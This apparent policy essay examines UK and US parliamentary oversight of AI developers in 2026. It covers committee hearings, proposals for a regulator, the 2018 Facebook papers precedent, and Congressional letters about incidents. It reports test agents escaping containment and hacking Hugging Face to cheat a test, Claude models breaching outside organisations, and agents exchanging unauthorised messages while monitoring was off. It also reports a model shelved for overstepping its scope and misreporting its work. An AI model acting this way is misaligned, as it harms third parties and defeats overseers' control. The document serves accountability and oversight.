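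Byrne called this "disarray among the tech giants", but it had been public for months. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) described it in July as a split between the companies' chiefs. Anthropic's Dario Amodei wanted a US federal agency that could, from its first day, block a release. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind preferred a standards body that the industry would pay for and the government would oversee. Its reviews before release would be voluntary at first and could later become a condition of selling a model. Sam Altman of OpenAI proposed a US-led international forum to certify companies and countries. In September OpenAI also called for mandatory national rules, including independent assessments, according to TechRadar's *Nowhere in the world, including the UK*. Computer Weekly's *Transnational AI regulation needed to protect human rights in the UK* reported that Sherman had told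 another parliamentary committee in February that the British strategy was "a really thoughtful and sensible approach".

The hearing put these positions on Parliament's record, so if Anthropic or OpenAI later lobbies against a British bill, MPs can quote its own witness. But a company commits itself to very little by agreeing to "mandatory rules" in general. It can still fight over who may examine the model, how many days it has to report an incident, and who pays. Amodei's agency could stop a launch, whereas Duff Gordon would start with a duty to report incidents, which mostly informs the government after something has gone wrong.

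### A promise to stop, and nobody to say stop

OpenAI and Anthropic also told MPs how they would respond to a warning from AISI or an intelligence agency. According to TVN24's *Deklaracja OpenAI i Anthropic w sprawie niebezpiecznych modeli AI*, Duff Gordon said OpenAI would investigate at once and could halt training or deployment, or decide not to release the model. Booth-Smith said Anthropic would withdraw a model if an agency gave it convincing evidence of danger. Both added that their companies could not always switch off a model that another company was hosting.

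On the next panel, De Zoete explained that AISI does not certify, approve or reject models. He accepted that AISI cannot stop a company from releasing a model that AISI considers dangerous. MPs asked Little whether the whole regime was voluntary, and she replied that for the moment it was.

Together, these answers make the companies' promise look weaker than it sounded. AISI gives developers a list of weaknesses rather than a verdict, and it has so far found at least one weakness in every leading model it has tested. Developers must therefore be used to launching models that AISI has told them have weaknesses. The company also decides whether the evidence is convincing. Booth-Smith could have told MPs whether AISI had given Anthropic such evidence about Fable 5 before the June launch and, if not, what kind of finding would have been enough.

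Byrne said the next day that officials had also admitted that the government "has still not decided how or when it will act".

### The model that OpenAI did not release

Duff Gordon cited one actual decision, telling MPs that OpenAI had scrapped the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because "it didn't refuse enough, it hadn't progressed enough with alignment". He called this evidence that OpenAI "takes safety really seriously" and is not racing to the bottom, according to LBC's *OpenAI ‘not racing to the bottom’ on AI safety, MPs told*.

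It is fairly easy to believe that OpenAI dropped Astra because it did badly on safety, since OpenAI had every reason to avoid the embarrassment of cancelling a flagship model the day before a developer conference. A single cancelled launch is much weaker evidence that OpenAI is a careful company in general.

Even the first claim leaves a discrepancy unresolved. Saachi Jain of OpenAI had said that Astra did worse than its predecessor on two evaluations, and had described problems with scope and honesty. Duff Gordon spoke of refusals. Testers measure whether a model refuses requests it should turn down separately from whether it exceeds its scope by doing things nobody asked for. "Hadn't progressed enough" is also milder than "did worse". Both people may have been loosely describing the same results, but MPs could not tell without seeing them.

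So the MPs first needed the names of the two evaluations, both models' scores and the number of runs. If, hypothetically, the old model misbehaved in 2% of runs and the new one in 3%, 200 runs of each would produce four failures against six, a difference that could easily be chance. With 20,000 runs of each, the difference would be 400 against 600, and the new model would clearly be worse.

MPs also needed to know what standard the model had to meet and when OpenAI had set it. If staff wrote down a threshold before the tests and the model missed it, the rule worked and might work again. If managers relied on their own judgement because the results made them uneasy, they might decide differently in a month when a competitor has just launched something better. A dated document would settle which of these happened.

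A company that did not care about safety might also have dropped the model, because an assistant that oversteps its instructions and misreports what it has done is a bad product as well as an unsafe one. Programmers would soon complain about a coding tool that reported work it had not done.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that MPs start out thinking it equally likely that OpenAI is careful or careless. If a careful company would shelve such a model nine times in ten, and a careless one three times in ten, the news should raise their confidence that OpenAI is careful from 50% to 75%. But if a careless company would shelve it eight times in ten for fear of annoying customers, their confidence should rise only to 53%. To tell which case applies, MPs would need the internal papers on the decision, including what the product team thought of the model.

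MPs would also need to look at the launches that went ahead. OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra, and AISI published unflattering simulation results for that model on the same day the Wall Street Journal reported that its successor would not be released. If GPT-6 Astra is the predecessor that Jain meant, GPT-6.1 did worse on two evaluations than a model that was itself doing poorly in outside tests. MPs could have used information that was already public to ask how GPT-6 Astra had met the standard for release.

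Shelving a public release does not stop a company from using the model internally. Duff Gordon's statement, as reported, covers only the release. MPs would have had to ask whether OpenAI's own engineers were still running Astra, on what work, and with what limits.

MPs had to rely on Duff Gordon's word and Jain's remarks to one newspaper. The committee could not have asked about Astra in its letters of 22 September, because the news broke six days later. But it had two weeks between the news and the hearing to ask OpenAI for the test results. It could also have asked AISI's director, who appeared an hour after Duff Gordon, whether AISI had tested the shelved model and agreed with the decision. No press account reports such an exchange. De Zoete might have refused to answer, as ministers often have about particular models, but MPs would then at least have known that they had only OpenAI's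 word for its claim.

### The ten gaps

The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026), published on 18 November, praises AISI's work and explains why Britain cannot depend on it. Voluntary cooperation does not guarantee that AISI will get a model before release, that a company will disclose an incident, or that anyone will act when AISI's assessment differs from the company's.

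The committee identifies ten gaps. The table lists the five most directly relevant to a decision to release a model, with the remedies as summarised in the Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security*.

| Gap | Position in October 2026 | What the committee wants |
|---|---|---|
| Access to models | AISI tests a model if the developer agrees | Powers in law to obtain access |
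| Verification of safety claims | Each company applies its own thresholds and judges whether it has met them | Developers of high-risk systems must back up their claims and give independent evaluators meaningful access |
| Evidence before release | No duty to prove safety first | A compulsory assessment that outsiders scrutinise, and a new one after any material change |
| Incident reporting | Fragmented arrangements | Compulsory reports of incidents and near misses |
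| Power to stop a release | None; AISI can only advise | A regulator able to delay, prohibit or suspend |

The other five are the lack of a definition of acceptable harm, weak controls on training and internal deployment, weak safeguards for irreversible releases, poor routes to compensation, and poor protection for whistleblowers. Irreversible release mainly concerns open-weight models, which anyone can download and copy, so a recall order would come too late. Booth-Smith's assurance to MPs shows why the committee was concerned about internal deployment. He said, "For our deployed models, we think they are safe," which leaves out any model that Anthropic has built but not deployed.

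Access has to come first, since an evaluator cannot verify a claim about a model it has never seen. At present, when a developer refuses access, AISI goes without it, as it did with Mythos 5.1, and Parliament may learn of the refusal from a newspaper. If there were a legal power to demand access, a developer that refused would be breaking the law, and a regulator would have a record of the refusal that MPs could ask about.

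**Verification** is the third gap on the committee's list. All four developers said they would not release an unsafe model, but each defines "unsafe" differently, so they could all say this honestly while accepting quite different levels of danger. An outside evaluator could check whether a company had met its own threshold, but this would offer little assurance if the threshold were too low. Verification therefore depends heavily on closing the first gap, the missing definition of acceptable harm. Given the disagreements that the Library describes, that gap may also be the hardest to close.

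The committee hopes that testing and certifying AI will become a British export industry. That could pay for more evaluators than the state can afford, but those evaluators could depend on developers for business and be reluctant to fail them. A regulator could reduce this problem by choosing the evaluator for each developer.

**Evidence before release** would move the burden of proof from AISI to the company. Today AISI has to find a problem, often in a short time, and persuade the company to take it seriously. Under the committee's plan, the company would have to show that a high-risk system was safe enough before deploying it. The requirement to reassess after a material change would keep the findings up to date, but only if the law defines "material". A company that updates a model every few days will want a high threshold, but many small changes can add up to a large one.

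**Incident reporting** is the easiest of the five to obtain, because OpenAI's witness named it as the place to start. The committee wants it to include near misses. Under a broad definition, GPT-6.1 Astra's behaviour could have counted as one, since OpenAI caught it before release. A regulator might then have had the two test results in September, and MPs could have asked the regulator for them. If the definition covered only events outside the company, OpenAI would have had nothing to report. Whoever drafts the bill will also have to decide whether the reporting duty covers AISI, whose tests led to attempted attacks on real people and organisations in July.

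A power to stop a release would replace the promises that Duff Gordon and Booth-Smith made. The committee wants this power to apply before release too, so that a regulator could pause high-risk training and testing. That makes sense because when agents escaped from test environments over the summer, the damage came before any public launch. This would also be the hardest power to use well. A regulator would need staff who can tell a dangerous training run from an ordinary one, and those people are scarce and expensive.

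### A regulator separate from AISI

The committee wants an AI Safety and Security Bill in the next parliamentary session and a new regulator to enforce it. Ministers would decide which risks society should accept, and AISI would supply the technical evidence. The regulator would apply the rules, with powers to demand independent verification of a company's safety claims and to halt deployments.

Others had proposed different designs. PoliticsHome's opinion article *Labour must deliver its promised AI bill* argued for giving AISI itself the regulatory powers. The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* argued that AISI should be independent of government but should not have those powers, because becoming a regulator would threaten its standing as a trusted technical body. In *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level*, Ritchie starts from the opposite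 worry, that AISI could only give advice if it found a serious risk.

The committee's plan is meant to satisfy both camps by keeping AISI as a research body that companies can talk to frankly and giving another body the power to punish them. I don't expect this separation to protect all of AISI's goodwill with companies, and ministers shouldn't expect it to either.

A developer will know that whatever it shows AISI may reach the regulator and delay a launch, so it will probably share less voluntarily than it does now. The plan therefore depends on the power to obtain access.

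Making ministers responsible for the limits would especially help Parliament, because ministers and companies could no longer simply shift responsibility to each other. MPs could ask the minister why the limit was at that level and the regulator why the model had passed.

### What Parliament would be told

According to the Society for Computers & Law, the committee thinks Parliament, the public and the companies all have a right to know who decided the limits and what evidence they relied on. Parliament should also know how a company can contest a limit and who steps in after a breach.

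This would tell MPs how the system works but not, by itself, what happened with a given model. An MP could know who sets the limit on cyber abilities without knowing how close GPT-6 Astra came to it. The science committee's 2024 list was more useful in this respect because the committee asked for the findings on each model and any change that a developer had declined to make. A bill could combine the two by requiring the regulator to report to Parliament on every high-risk release, with dangerous technical detail going to a few members in private.

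The committee will also keep its inquiry open. It has promised to track commitments, return to unanswered questions and test companies' claims against independent evidence, and the Astra claim would be a good one to start with.

### Cost, speed and distance

Strict rules could help the large companies they are meant to restrain. TechRadar notes that a developer with billions of dollars can afford independent testing far more easily than a small one can. To address this, the committee proposes putting the duties on systems designated as high-risk, which would spare most small firms if ministers designate only a few systems.

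*Guardrails for growth* also argues that safeguards will pay for themselves, because people adopt technology they trust. It calculates from OECD estimates that AI could add up to £38 billion a year to British output. The bottom of the range would be about £12 billion. Neither figure measures how much of the gain depends on regulation, so the economic case for the bill is plausible but untested.

Speed is a harder problem, because a bill in the next session would take months to pass and the regulator would then have to hire people, while developers release new models every few weeks. The committee accepts that regulation must become more flexible, and proposes specific rules alongside a general duty on developers to prevent harm, which can cover dangers nobody had thought of when Parliament passed the law. The Tony Blair Institute would leave thresholds, test methods and reporting formats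 out of the bill so that officials could keep them up to date. MPs would then be voting on a framework before officials had set its most important numbers.

Ministers most often object that the developers are abroad. The committee concedes that most of the advanced models are built by American and Chinese firms, which are beyond the reach of British law. On 6 December the Business Secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, said that Britain could lose access to frontier models if it forced companies to allow independent testing. According to Nation.Cymru's *UK cannot pass a law to make AI risks go away*, he argued that having "no one to regulate" would be just as bad as having all the companies and no rules.

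Reynolds has a point. Britain is a modest share of these companies' market, and Sherman has told Parliament that Meta does not build separate models for different countries. Such a company would have to meet a British demand in the model it sells everywhere, or leave Britain out. But AISI lost early access to Mythos 5.1 even though no British law had provoked the loss, so keeping the system voluntary does not secure access either. Two of the four companies had also just told MPs that they wanted binding rules, so they are less likely to leave over the principle. The US government might be a bigger obstacle than the companies.

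The risk also depends on the proposal. A company might well hold back a model rather than give a foreign regulator access to it before launch, but it seems very unlikely that one would leave the British market because it had to report serious incidents. Reynolds's argument is therefore much stronger against the access power than against incident reporting, and ministers could introduce incident reporting while they negotiated over the access power.

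Ministers' own plans for reducing dependence on the US will take years. In July, in evidence published as the Business and Trade Committee's *Artificial Intelligence, business and the future of the workforce* (2026), Byrne asked Narayan how Britain could become less dependent, given that the US had recently delayed British access to advanced models. Narayan talked about securing enough chips, finding more suppliers and building some technology at home. He hoped this would give Britain more leverage over the next five years than it had in the previous 15 to 20.

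### The government's reply so far

Governments normally answer a select committee report within two months, which would mean by mid-January 2027. Reynolds's interview suggests that the government's answer on testing will be a retreat from what Labour once proposed. Before becoming technology secretary, Peter Kyle said the party would legislate to "require the Frontier AI labs to release their safety data", according to PoliticsHome.

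Andy Burnham's appearance before the Liaison Committee on 30 November was more encouraging for Byrne. According to LBC, two of the Prime Minister's four aims for the G20 are that developers should disclose risks and report incidents swiftly, and that independent experts should be able to check how developers manage those risks. These aims closely match two of the gaps the committee identified. But IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'* reports that Burnham wants to close them by international agreement, and in the meantime has asked companies to be transparent and offered them AISI's help with evaluation.

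Burnham hopes that G20 leaders will sign a "Manchester compact" in November 2027. One of those leaders, US President Donald Trump, has dismissed the need for international guardrails, according to the Associated Press's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026). The committee also supports an international convention, and wants ministers to publish their G20 objectives within three months of its report. But it insists that seeking an agreement must not delay safeguards at home. If ministers wait for the compact, developers will release models for at least another year with no British law requiring them to show anyone their test results.

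## How the Commons obtained Facebook's internal documents in 2018

A Commons committee can sometimes see a technology company's private papers without a new law. In late 2018, one committee obtained Facebook's (now Meta's) internal emails, although a Californian court had sealed them.

The Digital, Culture, Media and Sport (DCMS) Committee, chaired by the Conservative Damian Collins, was investigating disinformation. It had become interested in Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that had acquired Facebook users' data through a quiz app. According to the Committee's *Disinformation and ‘fake news’* (2019), the inquiry lasted over 18 months and heard from 73 witnesses. Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, refused three times to testify.

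Facebook sent its chief technology officer, Mike Schroepfer, whom MPs questioned for five hours in April 2018. He left dozens of questions to be answered later in writing, according to PoliticsHome's *Mark Zuckerberg threatened with summons over refusal to face MPs*. Collins said the committee would issue a formal summons for Zuckerberg's next visit to the UK if he still would not come.

### The man who brought the papers to London

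Six4Three, a small American app developer, was suing Facebook in San Mateo, California. Facebook had stopped letting developers see data about users' friends, and Six4Three alleged that Facebook had lured developers with this data and then withheld it from those that became too successful. Six4Three had obtained internal Facebook documents through the lawsuit.

Ted Kramer, the founder of Six4Three, came to London on business in November 2018. On 19 November the DCMS Committee ordered him to hand over Facebook's internal papers. Two days later it published a special report, *Mr Kramer's failure to comply with the Committee's Order* (2018). Kramer then handed over the papers "rather than risk being found to be in contempt of Parliament", according to the committee. It published 250 pages of the material on 5 December and more in February 2019.

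### What stood behind the order

Select committees get their power to send for people and papers from the House of Commons. If someone ignores a committee's order, the committee can ask the whole House to issue one. If the person ignores that order too, the House can refer the case to its Committee of Privileges, which investigates alleged contempts (conduct that obstructs Parliament's work).

The Serjeant at Arms, a Commons official, can serve a summons in person. John Benger, then Clerk of the House, thought this misleadingly suggested a court. In evidence published as the Committee of Privileges' *Select Committees and Contempts* (2019), he told MPs that the summons meant "we will publish a criticism of you" if the witness stayed away. The House can still fine and imprison people in theory, but it has fined nobody since about 1660 and last imprisoned someone in 1880. The Speaker could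 issue a warrant for a witness's arrest, but Mark Hutton, another senior clerk, doubted that the police would act on it.

Formally, Kramer had more to fear from the Californian judge than from the Commons. He may have overestimated what the Commons could do to him. He may also have been fairly willing to comply, since Six4Three stood to gain if Facebook's emails became public. The Committee of Privileges' *Select Committees and Contempts* (2021) reports that Collins later cited the case while discussing witnesses who want to help but are in a delicate position. If Kramer was one of them, the order worked much like the "friendly subpoena" that committees in Congress use, and the case is weak evidence that a Commons order can make somebody comply when they are determined to refuse.

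Parliamentary privilege gave Kramer less protection than it gave the MPs. Privilege, which rests on Article 9 of the Bill of Rights of 1689, bars courts from questioning Parliament's proceedings, so it covered the committee when it published the papers. The Hansard Society's *The DCMS Committee, Facebook and parliamentary powers and privilege* adds that the Californian courts could not act against a Commons committee either. But according to Collins, privilege did not cover Kramer when he handed the papers over. Facebook challenged him over this in California, asking whether he could have ignored the MPs and flown home. The case was still going on three years later.

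Facebook's question was a good one, because if Kramer could have left without any real penalty, he would find it hard to argue that Parliament had forced him to break the seal. The Commons' weak powers therefore hurt witnesses who cooperate, as well as helping those who defy it.

### Why the order could not reach Zuckerberg

A committee can summon a foreigner only while that person is in the UK. Collins (2019) told the Commons in April 2019 that the committee could therefore only invite Zuckerberg. The New Statesman reported that Collins had warned Zuckerberg would come under Parliament's jurisdiction the next time he entered the country, but Zuckerberg could avoid that by staying away. MPs could not expect the United States to send him either. Bernard Jenkin, another committee chair, told the Committee of Privileges that it was extremely difficult to extradite anyone from the United States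 for a political purpose.

Rupert Murdoch, also an American citizen, did answer a summons during the phone-hacking scandal, in which journalists at his newspapers had illegally listened to people's voicemail. He had a British broadcasting licence and a reputation in the country to protect, while Facebook needed no such licence.

The committee tried to make it more embarrassing for Zuckerberg to refuse to appear by inviting other parliaments to join it. On 27 November 2018, 24 elected members from nine countries, together representing 447 million people, questioned Facebook for part of a seven-hour session. Zuckerberg still did not come, and Richard Allan, a Facebook vice-president, answered for the company.

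### What MPs learned from the emails

Allan told the session that Facebook's controls limited who could access users' data and that privacy settings could not be overridden. He admitted that people might not understand the controls well.

MPs learned from the emails that when Facebook cut off developers' access to friends' data in 2014 and 2015, it kept that access open for selected companies on "whitelists", including Airbnb, Lyft and Netflix. One email discussion from November 2013 put the number of whitelisted apps at 5,200. The committee could not fully establish whether users had consented, so the emails alone do not prove that Allan's answer was false. Another witness, Ashkan Soltani, a former chief technologist at the US Federal Trade Commission, contradicted Allan more directly, saying that whitelisted apps could get users' data without permission.

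The emails were better evidence of how Facebook made its decisions. In January 2013 Twitter launched Vine, a video app that let people find their Facebook friends. A Facebook executive proposed cutting off Vine's access to Facebook's data the same day, and Zuckerberg replied, "Yup, go for it." In September 2013 a manager preparing slides for a talk to colleagues wrote that Facebook should tell apps to spend $250,000 a year on its new mobile advertisements to keep their access to data. In February 2015 an employee described a plan to collect call and text records from Android phones as "a pretty high-risk thing to do from a PR perspective", but expected the team responsible to go ahead anyway.

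MPs lacked this kind of information when OpenAI told them about GPT-6.1 Astra. They didn't know who had proposed the decision, who had approved it, what risks those people saw or what commercial reasons they had. People at Facebook wrote these emails for their work, years before any MP asked about them, so they had less reason to mislead than a witness preparing for a hearing.

### Facebook's reply

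Zuckerberg responded on his Facebook page within four hours of publication. He wrote that the emails were "only part of our discussions" and that Facebook had changed its rules to shut out "sketchy" apps, including the one behind the Cambridge Analytica scandal. Some of the developers Facebook removed had then sued to get the data back.

His point about selection was fair, because the papers came from a company that was suing Facebook and the committee then chose which of them to print. In October 2012, for instance, Zuckerberg suggested charging developers about 10 cents per user per year to read data. Someone who saw only that email would think Facebook had decided to sell access. Six weeks later, he was leaning towards giving apps access to their own users' friends for free if those apps let people share content back to Facebook. The committee printed both emails, but it was less careful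 when it described the link between advertising revenue and access as "set in stone" by autumn 2013, based largely on the notes for the talk.

But Facebook had the complete record, and could have published the rest of any discussion it thought the committee had misrepresented. Zuckerberg did not dispute in his post that the emails were genuine. There is also evidence of the whitelists from outside the lawsuit. Later that December, the New York Times reported from other internal documents that Facebook had given Microsoft, Amazon and Spotify preferential access.

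### Attempts to strengthen the powers

The same inquiry summoned Dominic Cummings, who had run the Vote Leave campaign. He ignored the summons and told the committee, "I'm calling your bluff." After being admonished, he gave evidence to a different committee for hours. Collins concluded in the DCMS Committee's *Chair comments on the Dominic Cummings Matter of Privilege* that Parliament's powers had been "tested to their limits and found wanting".

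Such refusals are rare. Benger estimated that about 3,000 witnesses appear in each parliamentary session. Committees issued one summons between 1992 and 2007 and 11 or 12 between then and 2019. Most of the people they summoned came, but the witnesses with the most to hide are the most likely to need a summons.

In May 2021 the Committee of Privileges published a draft bill that would make disobeying a committee's summons a crime punishable by a fine or imprisonment, Wired-Gov reported. The committee consulted on the bill and published revised proposals in June 2022. These were meant to make committees' powers enforceable and ensure that witnesses are treated fairly, according to the committee's announcement, *Privileges Committee publish further report on select committee powers following consultation* (2022).

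Lawyers warned that a witness charged with staying away would have to be given a fair trial, which includes hearing any "reasonable excuse". Lord Judge, a former Lord Chief Justice, told the Committee of Privileges that a defendant might claim to have seen MPs bully earlier witnesses. The court would then have to examine a committee's behaviour, which Article 9 normally prevents. Robert Neill, who chaired the Justice Committee, asked MPs to imagine the damage to the House if a jury acquitted. Lord Judge still thought that a statute was the only real solution. He suggested that a judge might first give a convicted witness a conditional discharge, so that someone who gave evidence within, say, three months would escape punishment.

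Jenkin presented the 2022 report to the Commons and said he expected the government to struggle to find time for the bill, according to Parallel Parliament's *Committee of Privileges*. Ministers responded that October. UK Parliament's *Select Committees and Contempts* records that the inquiry closed on 30 May 2024. No government bill appears to have followed. MPs who want to compel a witness from an AI developer today have the same powers that Cummings defied.

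### Using the same powers on an AI developer

The bill would not have brought Zuckerberg to London anyway, because making it a crime to ignore a summons does not extend the summons to California. The US Congress can subpoena a Californian company, but a Commons committee that wants the company's papers has to find somebody in Britain who has them.

In 2018 a Commons committee obtained Facebook's internal emails largely by luck. A company facing Facebook in court held them, and its founder travelled to London during the committee's inquiry and handed them over when pressed. A committee investigating OpenAI or Anthropic could watch for lawsuits against them and for litigants visiting the UK, but it could not plan an inquiry around such a visit. Employees can also disclose internal documents, as Frances Haugen later did at Facebook.

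The Commons could use the same legal powers on AI developers. A committee can order anyone in Britain to produce documents, whatever their nationality, and can publish what it gets. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, so its leaders are much easier to summon than Zuckerberg was. If a company is based in California, MPs could order staff in its British office to produce the documents. The Kramer case does not settle whether those staff would have to fetch files held in America. They would also face the same risk as Kramer, since their employer could take legal action against them in the American courts. The committee should at least give them a formal order, so that they could show they had not volunteered the papers.

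Unlike Murdoch, AI developers have no licence at stake. The AI regulator that MPs proposed in November 2026 might change that, because a company that needed a regulator's permission to release its next model would have good reason to avoid a public finding of contempt.

Even a successful order might come too late to affect a release. The Facebook emails were between three and six years old when MPs published them. Old papers could still show a committee whether a company tended to follow its own safety rules under commercial pressure, but MPs would need help to understand them. The DCMS Committee hired a consultancy to analyse a separate set of data it received. The logs of a model evaluation would be harder to understand than the emails, which Facebook's managers wrote in fairly plain English.

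The law also has a gap for members of the House of Lords, who can decline to appear before a Commons committee. Under a Lords standing order, a peer whom a Commons committee asks to attend may do so "if the Lord thinks fit" (UK Parliament, 2025). A minister confirmed in 2004 that peers are free to judge for themselves (Hansard, *HL Deb 16 March 2004 vol 659 c29WA*, 2004). The rule makes no exception for a peer whom the committee wants to question about a paid job. Anthropic's witness in October 2026, Lord Booth-Smith, is its head of policy for Europe, the Middle East and Africa, according to LBC. He attended voluntarily, as Allan, also a peer, had done for Facebook.

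MPs have faced this problem before. Lord Patten and Lord Hall, who both held senior BBC posts, were reluctant to appear before the European Scrutiny Committee in the run-up to an election because they were worried about the BBC's editorial independence. One MP suggested to the Committee of Privileges that a committee should be able to call a peer as the holder of an outside post. Lord Judge agreed in principle, and said he would not support a system in which a peer could refuse to attend but the same company's managing director could not. But the Privileges Committee's chair had said in October 2021 that the committee was not proposing a new power to summon peers. For now, if Lord Booth-Smith declined an invitation, MPs would have to send their order to one of his London colleagues who is not a member of the Lords.

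## The US Congress investigates the OpenAI and Anthropic containment failures

Congress, unlike the Commons, can order a Californian company to hand over its papers. In July 2026 it had an obvious reason to do so, because OpenAI and Anthropic had both admitted that models they were testing had got onto the internet and into other organisations' systems. But most of the members who wanted answers had no power to compel the companies to respond, so they wrote letters instead.

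### What the companies disclosed in July

Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and code for other developers, announced on 16 July that an intruder had got into its systems and that it suspected an AI agent. Five days later OpenAI said the agent was its own. OpenAI had been testing its models' hacking abilities with some safeguards lowered, and the models had left the test environment and broken into Hugging Face to cheat on the test. The two models were GPT-5.6 Sol and a research model that OpenAI said it had never intended to release.

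Anthropic then checked 141,006 of its own test runs and reported on 30 July that Claude models had entered the systems of three real organisations, the first in April. The Next Web's *House Democrats want AI CEOs under oath* points out that no regulator caught any of these incidents. Congress was relying on blog posts from the companies responsible and on Hugging Face's own announcement.

Lawmakers did not know how often models had done this before, who inside the companies had noticed, or whether anyone could have stopped it sooner. They also did not know whether the companies were using the same models for other work or were about to release similar ones.

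### The letters of 10 August

The first request came on 31 July, when Andy Ogles, the Republican chair of the House subcommittee on cybersecurity, and Delia Ramirez, its senior Democrat, asked OpenAI for a briefing. In their letter, they were concerned that OpenAI had apparently failed to detect the activity as it happened (House Homeland Security Committee Democrats, 2026). OpenAI had some reason to take a committee chair's request seriously, but briefings are normally private and are not given under oath.

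On 10 August House Democrats made much more detailed requests. Greg Casar, who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, and Doris Matsui led 29 members in asking OpenAI 23 numbered questions and 22 members in asking Anthropic 17. They asked both companies to reply by 24 August and to publish the logs of what the agents did.

In their letter to OpenAI, members of Congress asked how many times in the past year a model used inside the company had acted outside its authorised limits, and how many of those events OpenAI had disclosed to anyone (Office of Rep. Greg Casar, 2026). Both questions were about facts that somebody could later check, unlike most of the questions a Commons committee sent the same companies six weeks later.

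Reuters had reported that monitoring systems were disconnected during earlier OpenAI tests, according to *US House Democrats press Anthropic, OpenAI about rogue AI agents* (Rozen, 2026). The House Democrats asked OpenAI to describe each case. The disconnections could matter well beyond the Hugging Face incident, because a developer that was not monitoring a model during a test may have missed bad behaviour and released the model anyway.

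Other questions were directly relevant to deployment decisions. Members asked what risk level OpenAI had given the models under its safety framework, who had assigned it and when, and whether the required safeguards were in place before the test began. OpenAI was reportedly about to show its most powerful model to the White House, so members also asked whether that model came from the same family as the ones that had attacked Hugging Face.

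Anthropic had classed its three incidents as operational failures rather than alignment failures, saying the models wrongly believed that the internet they could reach was simulated. The published evidence that they believed this seemed to be the models' own written reasoning. In the letter from the Office of Rep. Greg Casar (2026), members of Congress cited Anthropic's earlier research, which had found that such reasoning often leaves out what is really driving a model's behaviour, and asked whether the company had any other evidence.

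The demand to publish the logs was less well judged. A complete record of a successful attack might help someone repeat it, so the companies had a legitimate reason to refuse. Members could have asked to read the logs in private first.

### Why the companies could ignore the letters

The signatories were Democrats, and Republicans controlled both chambers. As The Next Web explains, members of the minority party cannot convene a hearing, compel a witness or issue a subpoena, so their letter has the same legal force as one from a journalist. A company may still answer to look cooperative, or because the minority may soon be the majority, but it can choose which questions to answer.

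The Democrats therefore also wrote to Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker of the House. In a letter signed by nineteen members, Casar, Ramirez and colleagues (2026) asked him to work with committees to immediately schedule open hearings where the chief executives of the largest AI companies would answer questions under oath. Johnson had met OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, in June and called the meeting very good and productive. A spokesman for Johnson did not respond when MeriTalk, a news site about government technology, asked about the letter.

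### What OpenAI and Anthropic answered

Anthropic replied on 24 August, the day of the deadline, and OpenAI replied a week later. Neither released its logs. On 2 September, Casar told both companies that their answers were "insufficient" and gave them until 15 September to provide better ones. He was about to sponsor a bill to pause advanced AI development, so the companies could not expect him to judge their answers generously. But readers can check his judgement, because *Casar Responds to OpenAI, Anthropic, Demands Greater Transparency About Major Security Lapses* (Office of Rep. Greg Casar, 2026) links to both replies.

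According to Casar (2026), OpenAI's reply pointed mostly to material that was already public, including a conference presentation, OpenAI's report of 26 August, and an assessment that two research groups, METR and Redwood Research, published the same day. The table compares some of the questions with what members had received by 2 September.

| What House Democrats asked OpenAI | What they had by 2 September |
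|---|---|
| When the trouble began and when OpenAI noticed | A timeline in OpenAI's report, starting on 12 May |
| How often models had reached the internet without permission | A footnote mentioning May and June, with no count |
| Each case of disconnected monitoring | Nothing |
| The models' risk level under OpenAI's safety framework | Nothing |
| The task and scoring that OpenAI gave the models | Descriptions, but not the originals |
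| Whether OpenAI had told any government agency | No agency named |
| The logs | Not released |

The timeline was damaging to OpenAI. Agents that were supposed to work separately began exchanging messages on 12 May. Later that month, an internal team saw an agent doing this and using the internet without permission, but did not understand what it meant. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *A Republican senator is now investigating OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident* that OpenAI's security staff noticed unusual activity on 19 July and connected it to Hugging Face the next day. Casar adds that OpenAI's security systems had flagged suspicious activity on 27 June and 5 July, and that testing continued both times.

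OpenAI had little to gain by inventing a missed warning, so this part of its report is easy to believe. OpenAI also published it about five weeks after the first disclosure, sooner than Congress could have compelled it to. The blanks in the table are harder to excuse, because OpenAI could have said what risk level it had given the models, and on what date, without helping anyone carry out an attack.

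Anthropic's reply had similar gaps. Casar (2026) complained that the reply gave no count of the times a model used inside the company had exceeded its limits. It also did not specify which models and dates the 141,006 runs covered, so members could not tell how thorough the search had been. Anthropic had started the search on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's disclosure, and Casar saw no sign that Anthropic's own systems would ever have caught the incidents.

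Anthropic did address the question of what its models believed. It told members that Mythos 5 had correctly recognised that its action would be a real attack if its surroundings were real, but had then convinced itself they were simulated. Anthropic had run further experiments on this but, according to Casar, reported very little about the results. Anthropic also said that the safeguards on its public models would have prevented the behaviour. This assurance bore most directly on whether those models were safe to sell, but nobody outside Anthropic could test it without the logs.

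### Senator Hawley's inquiry

On 9 September Josh Hawley, a Republican who chairs the Senate subcommittee on disaster management, opened an investigation into OpenAI. Solender and Curi (2026) reported in *Scoop* that he asked Altman 16 questions and set a deadline of 1 October. The inquiry did not cover Anthropic.

*Hawley probes OpenAI over Hugging Face breach* (Kapko, 2026) reports that Hawley wanted documents from OpenAI as well as answers, including internal communications and the reasoning behind its leaders' decisions. This went further than the House letters, since internal messages were what made the Facebook papers so useful to MPs in 2018. Hawley called it "reckless" that OpenAI had continued testing after noticing that its agents were misbehaving. OpenAI had rebuilt an affected service and resumed the tests in July, and the agents soon started exchanging messages again. Messages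 between the people who approved that restart would show what they had been told about the events of May.

Hawley also complained that OpenAI had "redacted many important details" about the main model involved. MeriTalk's *Hawley Opens OpenAI Probe Over Hugging Face Security Incident* identifies this as the internal research model, which accounted for 95% of the attack activity. The outside investigators had not been able to question it. Common Dreams' *Hawley Probe Into AI Breakout Called an Important Step* quotes Hawley as writing that "this is merely what we know" from what OpenAI had chosen to disclose and let its auditors examine.

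OpenAI may have had good reasons for some of the redactions, since details of an unreleased model could help a competitor or an attacker. But nobody in Congress had seen the full text, so only OpenAI could judge whether each redaction was necessary. A committee could judge the redactions for itself by reading an unredacted copy in private.

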